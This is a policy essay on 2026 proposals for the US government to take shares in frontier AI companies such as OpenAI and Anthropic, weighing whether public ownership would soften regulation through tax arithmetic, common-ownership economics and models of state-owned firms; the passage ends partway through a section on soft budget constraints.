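# Government Shareholders and AI Company Profits: Theory, Accounts and the Record of Public Stakes in Other Industries

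## The proposals for public stakes in AI companies, and who owns them now

In 2026 a US senator, the US president and the chief executive of OpenAI each raised the idea of the federal government owning shares in frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models. Would owning shares make the government want these companies to stay profitable, and therefore regulate them more gently? Does it matter that many of them make no profit?

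The few companies involved are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX; and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. A federal shareholder would own part of companies whose products the government can already restrict. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of an order meant to keep them from foreign nationals, according to a Reuters story that CTV News carried on 2 July. The administration had lifted the restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June.

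### What a share gives its owner

A share is a claim on a company's value and, usually, a vote. Someone who owns ten of a company's hundred shares gets a tenth of any dividend (cash paid to shareholders), a tenth of the price if a buyer takes over the whole firm, and a tenth of the votes when shareholders elect the board of directors. Votes matter mostly because they decide who sits on the board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. Companies can also issue classes of share with different voting rights. Non-voting shares carry a claim on dividends and value but no vote, and founders often keep a class with ten votes per share.

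Shareholders can make money from dividends or from a rise in the share price, and the price can rise long before the company makes a profit. Investors have put very high values on AI companies that lose billions of dollars a year, because they expect profits later.

States hold shares in several ways, and the 2026 proposals use the labels rather loosely. A state-owned enterprise is a company that the state controls through its shareholding, as France controls the electricity company EDF. If private investors also own a substantial part, the company is a mixed enterprise. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that usually holds small stakes in many companies for the financial return. Norway's, built from oil money, is the standard example. A golden share lets its holder veto named decisions, such as a sale of the company to foreigners, even if the share is worth almost nothing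 as an investment. Under arm's-length ownership, a separate body holds the shares and ministers do not direct the company.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, made the most far-reaching proposal. He argued for it at the start of June in a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, saying that AI models draw their value from books, computer code and conversations whose authors were never paid. He introduced the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June.

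The proposal would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in stock. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of each class of stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors, or to employees as pay, it would also have to issue an equal number to the Treasury. For companies that depend on new investment, this could matter nearly as much as the initial tax, because each time investors bought new shares, the Treasury would receive the same number without paying for them.

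The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from four kinds of AI business: data centers, computing hardware for AI, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. It would therefore cover chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as the makers of chatbots. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, so Alphabet, for example, could not keep Google DeepMind and its search engine in the same company.

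This breadth explains how the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, could value the fund at $7 trillion at current valuations. If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, together they are worth $14 trillion, but OpenAI was valued at only $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round. Most of the estimate must therefore come from other firms, presumably chipmakers and the AI arms of the large technology groups.

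Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value on direct payments to Americans and on things like health care and housing. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person, the sum that Sanders's office advertises. No payout may require the fund to sell its shares, so unless the managers chose to sell, the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Because the private half of the shares would carry the same rights, companies would have to pay out about $700 billion for the public to receive $350 billion. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies kept making no profit, he answered, "We will see what happens", and added that Americans could not lose money on shares they had not bought (Munis, 2026, *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*). The public would not lose a purchase price, but the fund would bear half of any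 fall in the companies' value, which would reduce the money for whatever Congress was financing from it.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would nominate its seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This is arm's-length ownership in form, but the commission would be an active investor. It would vote all the fund's shares and put as many representatives on each board as those shares allowed. Sanders's essay had promised "equal representation" on the boards, but the bill's wording is more cautious. Exactly half the votes would be enough to block a resolution but not to pass one alone. With half of each company and seats on every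 board, the fund would look more like a holding company for mixed enterprises than like Norway's fund.

The drafting also bears on the worry about profits. The commission's goals are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, which is the closest they come to profit. The fund's representatives could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it. The fund could not bail out a failing AI company, though this ban covers only the fund's own money, not the rest of the federal budget. The drafting cannot remove the link between the companies' market value and the yearly payment. The commission might ignore that link, but members of Congress, who would vote on both the payments and AI law, might find it harder to do so.

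Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### OpenAI's five percent and the White House

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been working on the idea for longer. He first pitched it to President Donald Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, the June 2026 report that made the talks public. In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper that recommended a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The passage that NOTUS quotes describes an ordinary investment fund that would hold diversified, long-term assets, both in AI companies and in the many firms that adopt AI. The paper left policymakers and companies to work out together how to fill the fund.

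The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had proposed to give the government 5% of its shares and wanted the other leading American AI companies to do the same. The shares would go into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Next Web calculated in *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) that OpenAI's part would be worth $42.6 billion at the March valuation. The Alaskan model is an imperfect fit because Alaska's fund receives cash and spreads it over many investments, while this one would start with shares in a handful of companies in one industry.

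The Next Web listed the shares' voting rights and who would run the fund among the unsettled points. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes a person familiar with the talks who called them "very preliminary", and reports that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government took its 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law on semiconductor subsidies, but no such law covers AI models. Altman had also met Sanders for nearly an hour and told him that he too wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50%, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

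Trump publicly took up the idea on 5 June, when he told reporters on Air Force One that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". According to a report cited by Munis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children. Bessent's proposal faces a legal obstacle because these accounts may hold only funds that track the broad US stock market, as the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025) explains. The U.S. Department of the Treasury has since agreed to accept gifts of stock in support of the accounts, but only stock that is already publicly traded.

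How the public holds its shares affects the conflict of interest. If the shares were spread across millions of children's accounts, no official would have a block of votes to cast, but millions of families would have a reason to care about the share price.

A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS in June that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported the same in July. Anthropic has instead floated a "digital dividend", which would be payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. A tax would give the government revenue that grows with the sector, but no shares, votes or board seats. Anthropic has not ruled out public ownership in general, and Sanders quotes its earlier proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I."

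No agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic had become public by early December 2026. Trump last commented on the two companies in an interview with TIME, where he said of taking a stake, "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan's (2026) summary of 1 October, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He later mused about a stake in Nvidia too, and White House officials said that people should take the remark seriously, according to Primack (2026) in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. By then the government held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Primack also reports that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to board papers unsealed in a lawsuit, which makes the word "voluntary" harder to accept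 at face value.

### The present owners

Any effect of a public stake has to be measured against the companies' current ownership, which is unusual. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Microsoft held 27% after the restructuring, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has about 26%. Employees and other investors own most of the rest.

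Control of OpenAI does not follow these percentages, because the Foundation also holds a special "Class N" share. This share gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The Foundation could sell all its ordinary stock and still choose the directors. This account comes from *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026). Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition critical of the company, and they complain that its articles of incorporation never define "safety and security decisions". The Class N share is in effect a golden share held by a charity, and it is stronger than the ones most governments hold. A 5% public stake could not outvote it. The Sanders bill might give the government the same powers, since a levy of half of every class of stock,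 read literally, would oblige OpenAI to issue a second Class N share to the Treasury. The bill has no rule for a disagreement between the two holders.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its counterpart to the Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their special class of stock lets them elect some of the directors. Anthropic designed that power to grow in stages until they elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the trust is weaker than it first appears. Aguilar and Bracy correctly name Anthropic among the rivals that have no charitable shareholder in control of their boards, but they don't mention the trust.

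The law obliges the Foundation to put its mission ahead of the share price. Yet its 26% stake is worth about $220 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so nearly everything it can ever spend on that mission depends on the price. This gives it much the same mixture of motives that critics fear in a government shareholder. Microsoft and the venture investors want their shares to gain value, so they press for a higher valuation first and for profit only later. So far they have accepted heavy losses for the sake of growth. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal OpenAI projections of $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029.

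Public benefit status reduces this less than the name suggests. Directors must balance the public purpose against shareholders' returns, but under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. A government with 5% of OpenAI would meet that threshold. An administration that wanted to could therefore, in principle, use a public stake to hold the company to its public purpose as well as to collect money from it.

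Both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had filed its first paperwork by July 2026, but *The State Buys In* (Universal Asset Owners) cites a Reuters report that it was considering a delay to 2027. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) reports that both listings had yet to happen in early October. A listing adds owners who can sell on any trading day and who read results every quarter. It also puts a public price on the shares, so a government that owned some would see each day how its own decisions about AI affected the value of its holding.

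## The argument that a government shareholder would protect AI profits

About a week after Senator Sanders published his essay, two writers who share most of his worries about AI came out against his remedy. They were Nathan Sanders, a namesake of the senator, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, agree that the public should have both influence over AI and a share of the money. They object to pursuing the two goals with one instrument. Their argument runs roughly like this:

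1. If the government owns shares in AI companies, public money rises and falls with the value of those companies.
2. That value rises when rules are lighter, when companies may take more from workers and users, when competitors are weaker, and when people adopt AI faster, even for purposes it doesn't suit.
3. The government has a good deal of influence over all of these.
4. Governments use their influence to protect money they count on.
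5. So a government that owns shares will regulate AI companies more gently than one that owns none.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about what governments do with their influence, which Sanders and Schneier support mainly with examples. They write that if Nvidia's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's holding would also double, so its managers would favor chip sales at home and abroad as keenly as any private investor. Exports are a good test case because the US government already restricts sales of advanced chips to China on security grounds, and each blocked sale would cost the fund money.

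Their historical examples are weaker. They blame Norway's slow climate policy on its wealth fund's oil shares, but the Norwegian state holds its 67% of the oil company Equinor outside that fund, and it would depend on oil taxes even if it owned no shares. They also point to public pension funds, whose duty to earn returns overrides any wish to steer companies. The Sanders bill would exempt its commission from such a duty, so the comparison fits other designs better than this one.

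The companies' willingness to give the public a stake may also support this argument. Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires are open to public ownership because they expect to get back more in friendly policy than they give up in stock. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in the British magazine Prospect, suggests that OpenAI's 5% could be a bargain price for protection against regulation, or for a ban on Chinese competitors' models. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If OpenAI's owners give away 5% of the company, friendlier policy has to raise its value by only about 5.3% for them to break even, but if they give away half, its value has to double. That would explain why Altman told the senator he could support public equity but not 50%, though a wish to avoid a bigger levy would explain it just as well.

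### What a stake adds to the tax

The government already has a large interest in corporate profits, because it taxes them. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, recalls the economist Dean Baker's argument that the corporate income tax is a kind of partnership. The government takes 21% of a company's profit and lets the company use losses to reduce later taxes. A public stake adds a claim on the profit left after tax.

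Let *t* be the tax rate and *s* the fraction of the shares that the state owns. From an extra dollar of profit the state first collects *t*. The remaining 1 − *t* belongs to the shareholders, and the state owns *s* of that. Its total share is therefore

*t* + *s*(1 − *t*)

Suppose a safety rule costs an AI company $1 billion of profit. The table shows how much the Treasury loses if the company pays the full 21% tax and if it pays no tax.

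| Public stake | State's share of an extra dollar at 21% tax | Treasury's loss at 21% tax | Treasury's loss if the company pays no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | $210 million | $0 |
| 5% | 24.95% | $249.5 million | $50 million |
| 50% | 60.5% | $605 million | $500 million |

At the full tax rate, a 5% stake raises the Treasury's loss by $39.5 million, or a little under a fifth, and a 50% stake nearly triples the loss.

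Whether this changes a decision depends on what else the official counts. Suppose the rule prevents $2 billion of harm, $400 million of which would have fallen on the federal budget, perhaps as health spending or unemployment benefits. An official who looks only at the budget would approve the rule if the government owned none of the company or 5% of it, but reject it if the government owned half. An official who counts everybody's gains and losses would approve it in all three cases, because the harm prevented exceeds the company's $1 billion loss, whoever owns the shares. The conflict therefore arises only for officials who care more about the government's money than about other people's.

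The percentages also don't show how owning differs from taxing. The corporate tax applies to every industry, so it gives the Treasury no reason to prefer a dollar of profit at OpenAI to a dollar at one of OpenAI's business customers. Suppose AI companies raise their prices and $1 billion of profit moves to them from those customers. With the tax alone, the Treasury's revenue doesn't change. If the Treasury also owned 5% of the AI companies, it would gain $39.5 million, and if it owned half, it would gain $395 million. A stake in OpenAI alone would likewise give the Treasury a reason to prefer OpenAI's profits to Anthropic's, which is one argument for including every AI company or none.

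All this assumes that the companies pay the full tax rate. The law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend, whose article with Sarah Polcz gave Senator Sanders the idea for his bill, told GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* that AI firms are "pretty much not paying anything in tax". Many have no profit to tax yet, and their past losses will offset some of their later profits. If the rate they actually pay is close to zero, the government has almost no financial interest in their profits now, and a stake would create one.

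Profits also have to reach the shareholders. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money, and each sale would shrink its holding. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that a fund with half of every company could regularly sell some shares without losing much influence, or could borrow against them. But an owner can worry about the share price even if it sells nothing. If investors value a company at 20 times its after-tax profit, a rule that costs it $1 billion a year lowers its market value by $15.8 billion and the value of a half stake by $7.9 billion. That loss would appear within days, while the lost tax revenue would be spread over many years and never appear as a single number.

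### Who would care about the money

The argument also assumes that officials care about the revenue, which is the hardest of its assumptions to judge. Income from the government's current shares goes back to the government with no use defined in advance, according to Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. A civil servant who drafts AI safety rules would never handle the extra $39.5 million from a 5% stake, and would hardly notice it in a federal budget of about $7 trillion. If the money goes into general revenue, the argument depends on a few senior officials who follow the portfolio's value and like to boast about it.

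A president who owed voters a yearly dividend would want AI companies to perform well enough to pay for it, most of all just before an election. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, contrasts this with older regulators such as the Civil Aeronautics Board, which needed their industries to do well to justify their own existence but did not owe anyone a dividend. The dividend incentive is plausible, though R Street offers no case in which a promised dividend led a government to relax a safety rule.

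In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, the journalist Hamilton Nolan worries less about officials than about the public. He fears that a fund would teach hundreds of millions of Americans to think about AI as investors instead of as citizens. People who worry about lost jobs, weakened unions, and machines that nobody can control would start to want higher profits, which AI companies will earn as they get better at replacing workers. He points to the experience of union pension trustees as evidence that an investment can overpower a political belief. Nolan thinks the public would be mistaken about its interests, since a government that issues its own currency can tax OpenAI or vote people money without waiting for share prices to rise. But the mistake would still benefit the industry.

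The sums per person are small. If the fund owned half of the company in the earlier example, which loses $1 billion a year to a new rule, yearly payments under the Sanders bill's 5% payout would fall by about $395 million, or a little over a dollar per American. A rational voter would give up a dollar for almost any worthwhile protection. Nolan would presumably answer that people don't do this calculation and would hear only that a new law threatens their AI check. He has no data on this, and the available polling doesn't settle it. Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans said in a June 2026 survey that AI companies should have to hand over half their stock, at a time when wariness of AI was growing. Those respondents want the money and distrust the industry, but none of them has received a payment yet.

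But ownership could also make politicians more cautious about AI. Avi-Yonah argues that if AI does serious harm, voters may blame a government that owned part of the company and failed to stop it. He expects fear of this blame to put politicians off investing. If they did invest, the same fear would give them a reason to prevent accidents, but also to play down any that happened.

Matt Bruenig, who defends the Sanders bill for the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, thinks the bill's critics are inconsistent. They warn that the state would regulate companies too little because it would put returns before prudence, but also that it would regulate them too much because officials have no personal stake in the returns. Bruenig replies that state owners can behave either way, depending on what the officials in charge are trying to do. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company,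 and Equinor make substantial profits, while the US Postal Service and Samhall, a Swedish state company with social aims, break even or lose money to pursue other goals.

He is right that public ownership doesn't guarantee that officials will seek profit. The contradiction is less clear, because the same politician can commit both faults. A minister may keep a loss-making plant open because voters can see the jobs, and delay a safety rule because they can't yet see the harm. If everything depends on officials' goals, the design of the fund matters a great deal, because a yearly check to every voter would give officials a new reason to seek profit.

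### Votes without money, money without votes

Bruenig also favors ownership because it lets officials make particular decisions quickly, without waiting years for a statute or a new regulation. He thinks a fast-moving and risky industry needs this. In his first term, Trump stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority from outsourcing some IT jobs. More recently, he used the government's golden share in U.S. Steel to keep a plant in Illinois open.

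Both times a president put visible jobs ahead of a company's costs, which is some evidence against the view that the state would be a greedy shareholder. But the golden share in U.S. Steel is a veto with no claim on profits, so the government lost nothing as an investor when it used it. The government can also sometimes act quickly without owning a stake. Bruenig observes that Trump had no trouble shutting down Anthropic's Fable model without owning any of the company. The government currently lacks a routine say in smaller matters, such as how long a company tests a model before release. Board seats would provide that, but boards decide in private, while regulators usually have to publish their proposals and defend them in court.

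Many of the bill's critics on the left worry about that control more than about the money. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Baker asks why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over business, when he already uses the power he has to enrich his family and silence critics. Bruenig finds this baffling. Baker's example of silenced criticism is the television network CBS, in which the government owns nothing, so it seems to show that presidents can bully companies without owning a stake in them. Baker took up the point in a later essay for his think tank, CEPR, writing that Trump's existing powers were bad enough and that a stake would add to them. He also wrote that the Supreme Court had just let the president choose who runs every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. If so, the rule that the president may remove the fund's commissioners only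 for cause would probably not survive. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the commission as modeled on the Federal Reserve, but that may not be enough to give it the same exception.

Baker would rather have companies give the government non-voting shares than pay corporate income tax. The government would receive 21% of the shares if the tax rate were 21%. Baker explains that it would get the same dividends as other shareholders and the same price in a buyback or takeover, so managers could cheat the government only by cheating their own shareholders too. Bankman and Gergen had proposed much the same in *How Trump’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Could Solve a Tax Problem* (The Washington Post, 2025).

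This would remove the votes but keep the financial interest. In the formula, *t* falls to zero and *s* rises to 21%, so the government still receives 21 cents of each extra dollar. Baker says he is only changing the form of the government's claim on profits, but in practice his plan would increase that claim, because companies that now avoid most of their tax could no longer do so. The plan has one advantage on conflicts of interest, because it covers every corporation. The Treasury would own the same fraction of an AI company as of the businesses that buy from it, so it would gain nothing when profit moved from one to the other.

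Non-voting shares held only in AI companies, on top of the ordinary tax, would have no such advantage. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect any voluntary deal between Trump and Altman to take this form, with "passive financial upside in place of any democratic say". With 5% of the shares, the government would take 24.95 cents of each extra dollar of profit, whether or not the shares had votes. The conflict that Sanders and Schneier describe involves regulators, export officials and members of Congress, who could all treat a company leniently without a shareholder vote.

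A golden share does the reverse, giving the government a veto without changing the Treasury's 21% interest. Avi-Yonah wants one in each leading AI company because he values public ownership for its power to regulate and doubts that it would raise much money. But a golden share would not address Baker's fear of the person holding the veto. Avi-Yonah considers the conflict of interest "somewhat mitigated" if Congress has to legislate for the stake, but a statute only makes the purchase more open. The members who passed it would still have to vote on AI rules the following year, knowing what the shares were worth.

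Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in a passage that Avi-Yonah quotes, say that payment in shares has the benefit that it "aligns the Treasury with investors", the same alignment their critics object to. They reason that a company could no longer avoid tax by reporting high earnings to its shareholders and none to the tax authorities.

### One owner for every rival

The Sanders bill and OpenAI's proposal would both make the public a shareholder in competing companies. Economists call this common ownership, and they have argued for years about whether it weakens competition. Suppose OpenAI cuts its prices and wins customers from Anthropic. An investor who owns only OpenAI gains if the new business outweighs the lower price. An investor who owns half of each company gains nothing from customers who switch, and loses on the lower price. This can matter even if the companies don't collude, as long as each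 company's managers serve their own shareholders.

Economists measure the effect with a profit weight, which is the value a company's managers put on a dollar of a competitor's profit, compared with a dollar of their own. A weight of 0 means ordinary competition, and a weight of 1 means that the two companies behave as if they had merged. In the standard theory the weight is

λ = Σ *vᵢrᵢ* / Σ *vᵢoᵢ*

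where, for each shareholder *i*, *v* is the share of votes in the company, *o* the share of its profits, and *r* the share of the competitor's profits.

This example for OpenAI assumes that votes follow shares, that the government is the only investor in both OpenAI and a competitor, and that only the government, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation have large enough stakes to count. With a 5% public stake in each company, OpenAI would give the competitor's profits about 0.02 times the weight it gives its own. With a 50% stake in each, the figure would be about 0.88. The calculation ignores the Foundation's special power to choose directors, which would lower both figures if the Foundation used it to resist the government.

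Economists disagree about whether managers behave this way. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, started the modern dispute with a study of American airlines, which share many large investors. They followed individual routes over time and found higher fares when the airlines on a route had more owners in common. High fares might have attracted the investors, so the researchers also looked at BlackRock's merger with another asset manager, BGI, which combined two sets of airline shares for reasons unrelated to ticket prices. Fares rose by 0.5% after that merger, according to *Reviving Antitrust Enforcement in the Airline Industry*, an article in the Michigan Law Review.

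Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, objected that the study's measure mixes ownership with the airlines' market shares, which depend on prices. The measure's link with fares remained when they replaced the real owners with made-up ones, but disappeared when they kept the real owners and replaced the market shares. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"*, answered that the test with made-up market shares does not hold market shares fixed, contrary to its designers' claim, because the substitute measure automatically tends to fall where the real shares rise.

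Each side has since reviewed the wider literature. Ederer and Tecu (2025), in *Common Ownership*, cite later airline studies that avoid the problem with market shares and still find an effect, although in one of them it is much smaller than the full theory predicts. They also cite a study of breakfast cereals in which prices better fit the assumption that companies pursue only their own profits. Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone (2023), in *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature*, find "relatively little evidence" of weaker competition in the newest studies with the most credible methods. Ederer and Pellegrino (2025), in *A Tale of Two Networks*, estimate that common ownership wasted between 3.5% and 13.2% of the total gains from trade in their model of the American economy in 2021, but this doesn't help to decide between the two sides because the model assumes that companies serve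 their shared owners.

The critics' best arguments are about index funds, and some of them are weaker when the owner is a government. Gerardi and colleagues doubt that managers know or follow the wishes of investors who hold small stakes in many companies. The Sanders commission would put its own representatives on every board, so managers could easily learn what it wanted. Ederer and Tecu cite a study in which companies' prices and margins rose after they began sharing a director with a competitor.

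Gerardi and colleagues also point out that an investor in the whole economy loses elsewhere when one industry raises its prices. If Vanguard helped oil companies charge more, the airlines in its portfolio would pay more for fuel. Azar and Vives (2021), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, tested this idea on airlines. Fares rose when airlines shared more owners with each other, and fell when they shared more owners with companies in other industries. A fund that held only AI companies would resemble the owners linked with higher fares, while a fund with Baker's 21% of every corporation would be closer to those linked with lower fares. The Sanders fund is harder to place because it would also own chipmakers and data centers. It would benefit if Nvidia charged OpenAI less, but Ederer and Tecu explain that savings between supplier and customer can't fully offset weaker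 competition among the companies that sell to the public.

Weaker competition is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the Sanders–Schneier argument. Companies that compete less usually charge more and sell less, which would slow the spread of AI. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over a similar effect in the coal industry. They alleged that the three investors had used their shares in competing coal companies to cut production, partly for the sake of the climate, while prices and profits rose. A public fund that wanted AI companies to race less could use its shares in the same way, and customers would pay higher prices.

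*Vanguard Settles on ESG* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and a set of "Passivity Commitments". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had told the court that antitrust law protects passive investors, but not those who use shares in competitors to reduce output across a market. The Sanders fund would be an active investor by design, and the two agencies best placed to object would belong to the same government as the fund.

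## Economic models of what politicians do with the firms they own

Sanders and Schneier worry that a government shareholder would want profits too much. Most economists who have modeled state ownership started from the opposite concern, that politicians who control a company spend its profits on something else. They wanted to explain why state airlines employ too many people, state banks lend to the ruling party's friends, and state factories open where they will win votes. None of their models is about AI, but they distinguish the right to a company's money from the right to decide what the company does, and the 2026 proposals differ greatly in how much of each right they include.

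### Who decides and who gets the profit

Economists traditionally presented public companies as a cure for market failures, because a state could keep a monopoly's prices fair or stop a factory from polluting if it owned them. In 1994, Shleifer and Vishny argued in *Politicians and Firms* that real state companies did not behave this way. Italy's state steel company had a plant near Naples that put people on the payroll and never produced anything. American city governments typically employed 20 to 30% more people than private contractors did for the same output. State companies in communist Eastern Europe were among the worst polluters. Shleifer and Vishny thought politicians knew about the waste and kept it because the people who benefited supported them.

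In their model, a politician and a manager bargain over how many unneeded workers a company employs. The manager acts for the private shareholders. Let *L* be the number of surplus workers, *w* the wage of each, *π* the profit before the company hires them, and *α* the fraction of the company that private shareholders own. The Treasury owns the rest. The jobs bring the politician support worth *B*(*L*). *T* is the net cost to the Treasury, counting both subsidies and lost dividends, and *C*(*T*) is what that cost does to the politician. Shleifer and Vishny assume that a dollar of public money hurts the politician by less than a dollar, because it is somebody else's. If *b* is a bribe from the manager to the politician, the two payoffs are

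Politician: *B*(*L*) − *C*(*T*) + *b*

Manager: *απ* + *T* − *wL* − *b*

The fraction *α* describes cash-flow rights, the claim on profits. Control rights, the power to set *L*, can belong to someone else. In an ordinary state company, politicians set *L* and the Treasury takes the profit. In a heavily regulated private company, politicians still set *L*, but private shareholders take the profit. Shleifer and Vishny call a company "corporatized" if managers set *L* and the Treasury takes the profit. In a truly private company, managers set *L* and private shareholders take the profit.

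If bribes are easy, none of these differences affects hiring. Suppose a surplus worker costs the company $100,000 and is worth $70,000 to the politician. A politician who controls hiring will accept, say, $85,000 to leave the job unfilled, and one who doesn't won't pay the company $100,000 to fill it. Either way, the company doesn't hire the worker. But Shleifer and Vishny consider limited corruption more realistic, because no court will enforce a corrupt bargain. They then assume no bribes at all, and under that assumption control matters a great deal.

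A politician in control makes the company hire until the private shareholders have no profit left, and pays for any further workers with public money. The cost to the Treasury is therefore

*T* = *wL* − *απ*

Suppose a politician wants a company that earns $100 million to hire 1,000 surplus workers at $100,000 each. If the state owns the whole company, the Treasury bears the full $100 million cost. If private investors own half, they bear $50 million. If private investors own the whole company and the politician controls hiring through regulation, the Treasury pays nothing. As long as each further dollar of public money is politically harder to get than the last, the politician will demand most from the company in which the Treasury owns least. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that a regulated private company may have more surplus workers than a state company, and that a government that sells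 its shares but keeps control can make overstaffing worse.

The same result is troubling for AI, where *L* could be safety testing. Shleifer and Vishny meant their model to explain overstaffed airlines, but they remark in a note that *L* can be anything politicians value, including something good for society, such as low pollution. The federal government already has some control without owning shares, because it can delay the release of an AI model. If it then acquires half the shares, half of any profit spent on testing would otherwise belong to the Treasury, so their model predicts that the government will demand less testing. This is the conflict Sanders and Schneier describe.

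The model probably exaggerates the effect, since no safety regulator reduces a company's profit to zero. It also covers only one period. A costly rule lowers the value of an AI company's shares even when the company has no profit this year for the politician to take, so an unprofitable company can still create a conflict.

When managers are in control, a politician has to buy surplus jobs with subsidies. The company then employs fewer surplus workers and gets more public money than it would under political control. Share ownership matters only once Shleifer and Vishny add a "decency" constraint, under which a government can't openly subsidize a company whose private owners are already doing well, because that would cause a scandal. Managers of a profitable company with large private shareholders then refuse the bargain and employ no surplus workers. A 5% non-voting stake in a profitable AI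 company would fit this case, and in the model it would barely change how the managers behave. An unprofitable company is easier to subsidize, since the government can tell voters that it is saving jobs.

Politicians in the model always want control. Once they have it, they prefer private investors to own the profits, because they can extract more from investors than from the Treasury. The golden share in U.S. Steel, which gives the government control but no profit, is close to what such a politician would choose. A politician in the model would have little reason to want non-voting shares, which provide profit without control, unless voters reward revenue. Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that they assume what politicians want instead of deriving it from elections. Politicians also don't always give the profit away, since Finland's state liquor monopoly, one of the paper's examples, charged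 monopoly prices.

### Why a funder keeps paying

A company has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs or close, and a soft one if its managers expect the state to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai (1986) argued in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that companies with soft constraints respond less to prices and waste more. He examined Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, the first socialist countries to decentralize some of their economic decisions, and also found symptoms in mixed economies. In a later essay with the same title, Kornai (2014) objected to confining the idea to socialist firms, and added that a single bailout doesn't create the problem, which arises only when managers come to expect further bailouts.

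Under a soft budget constraint, managers have less reason to avoid losses because they expect the government to cover them. The government, however, may have more reason to care about the company's income, since it expects to pay for losses even if it owns few shares. It could rescue the company without a vote on spending by sparing it a costly rule or protecting it from a competitor.

Most explanations of why governments keep funding failures were political, such as the fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a funder who cares only about profit can do the same, because money already spent no longer affects the decision.

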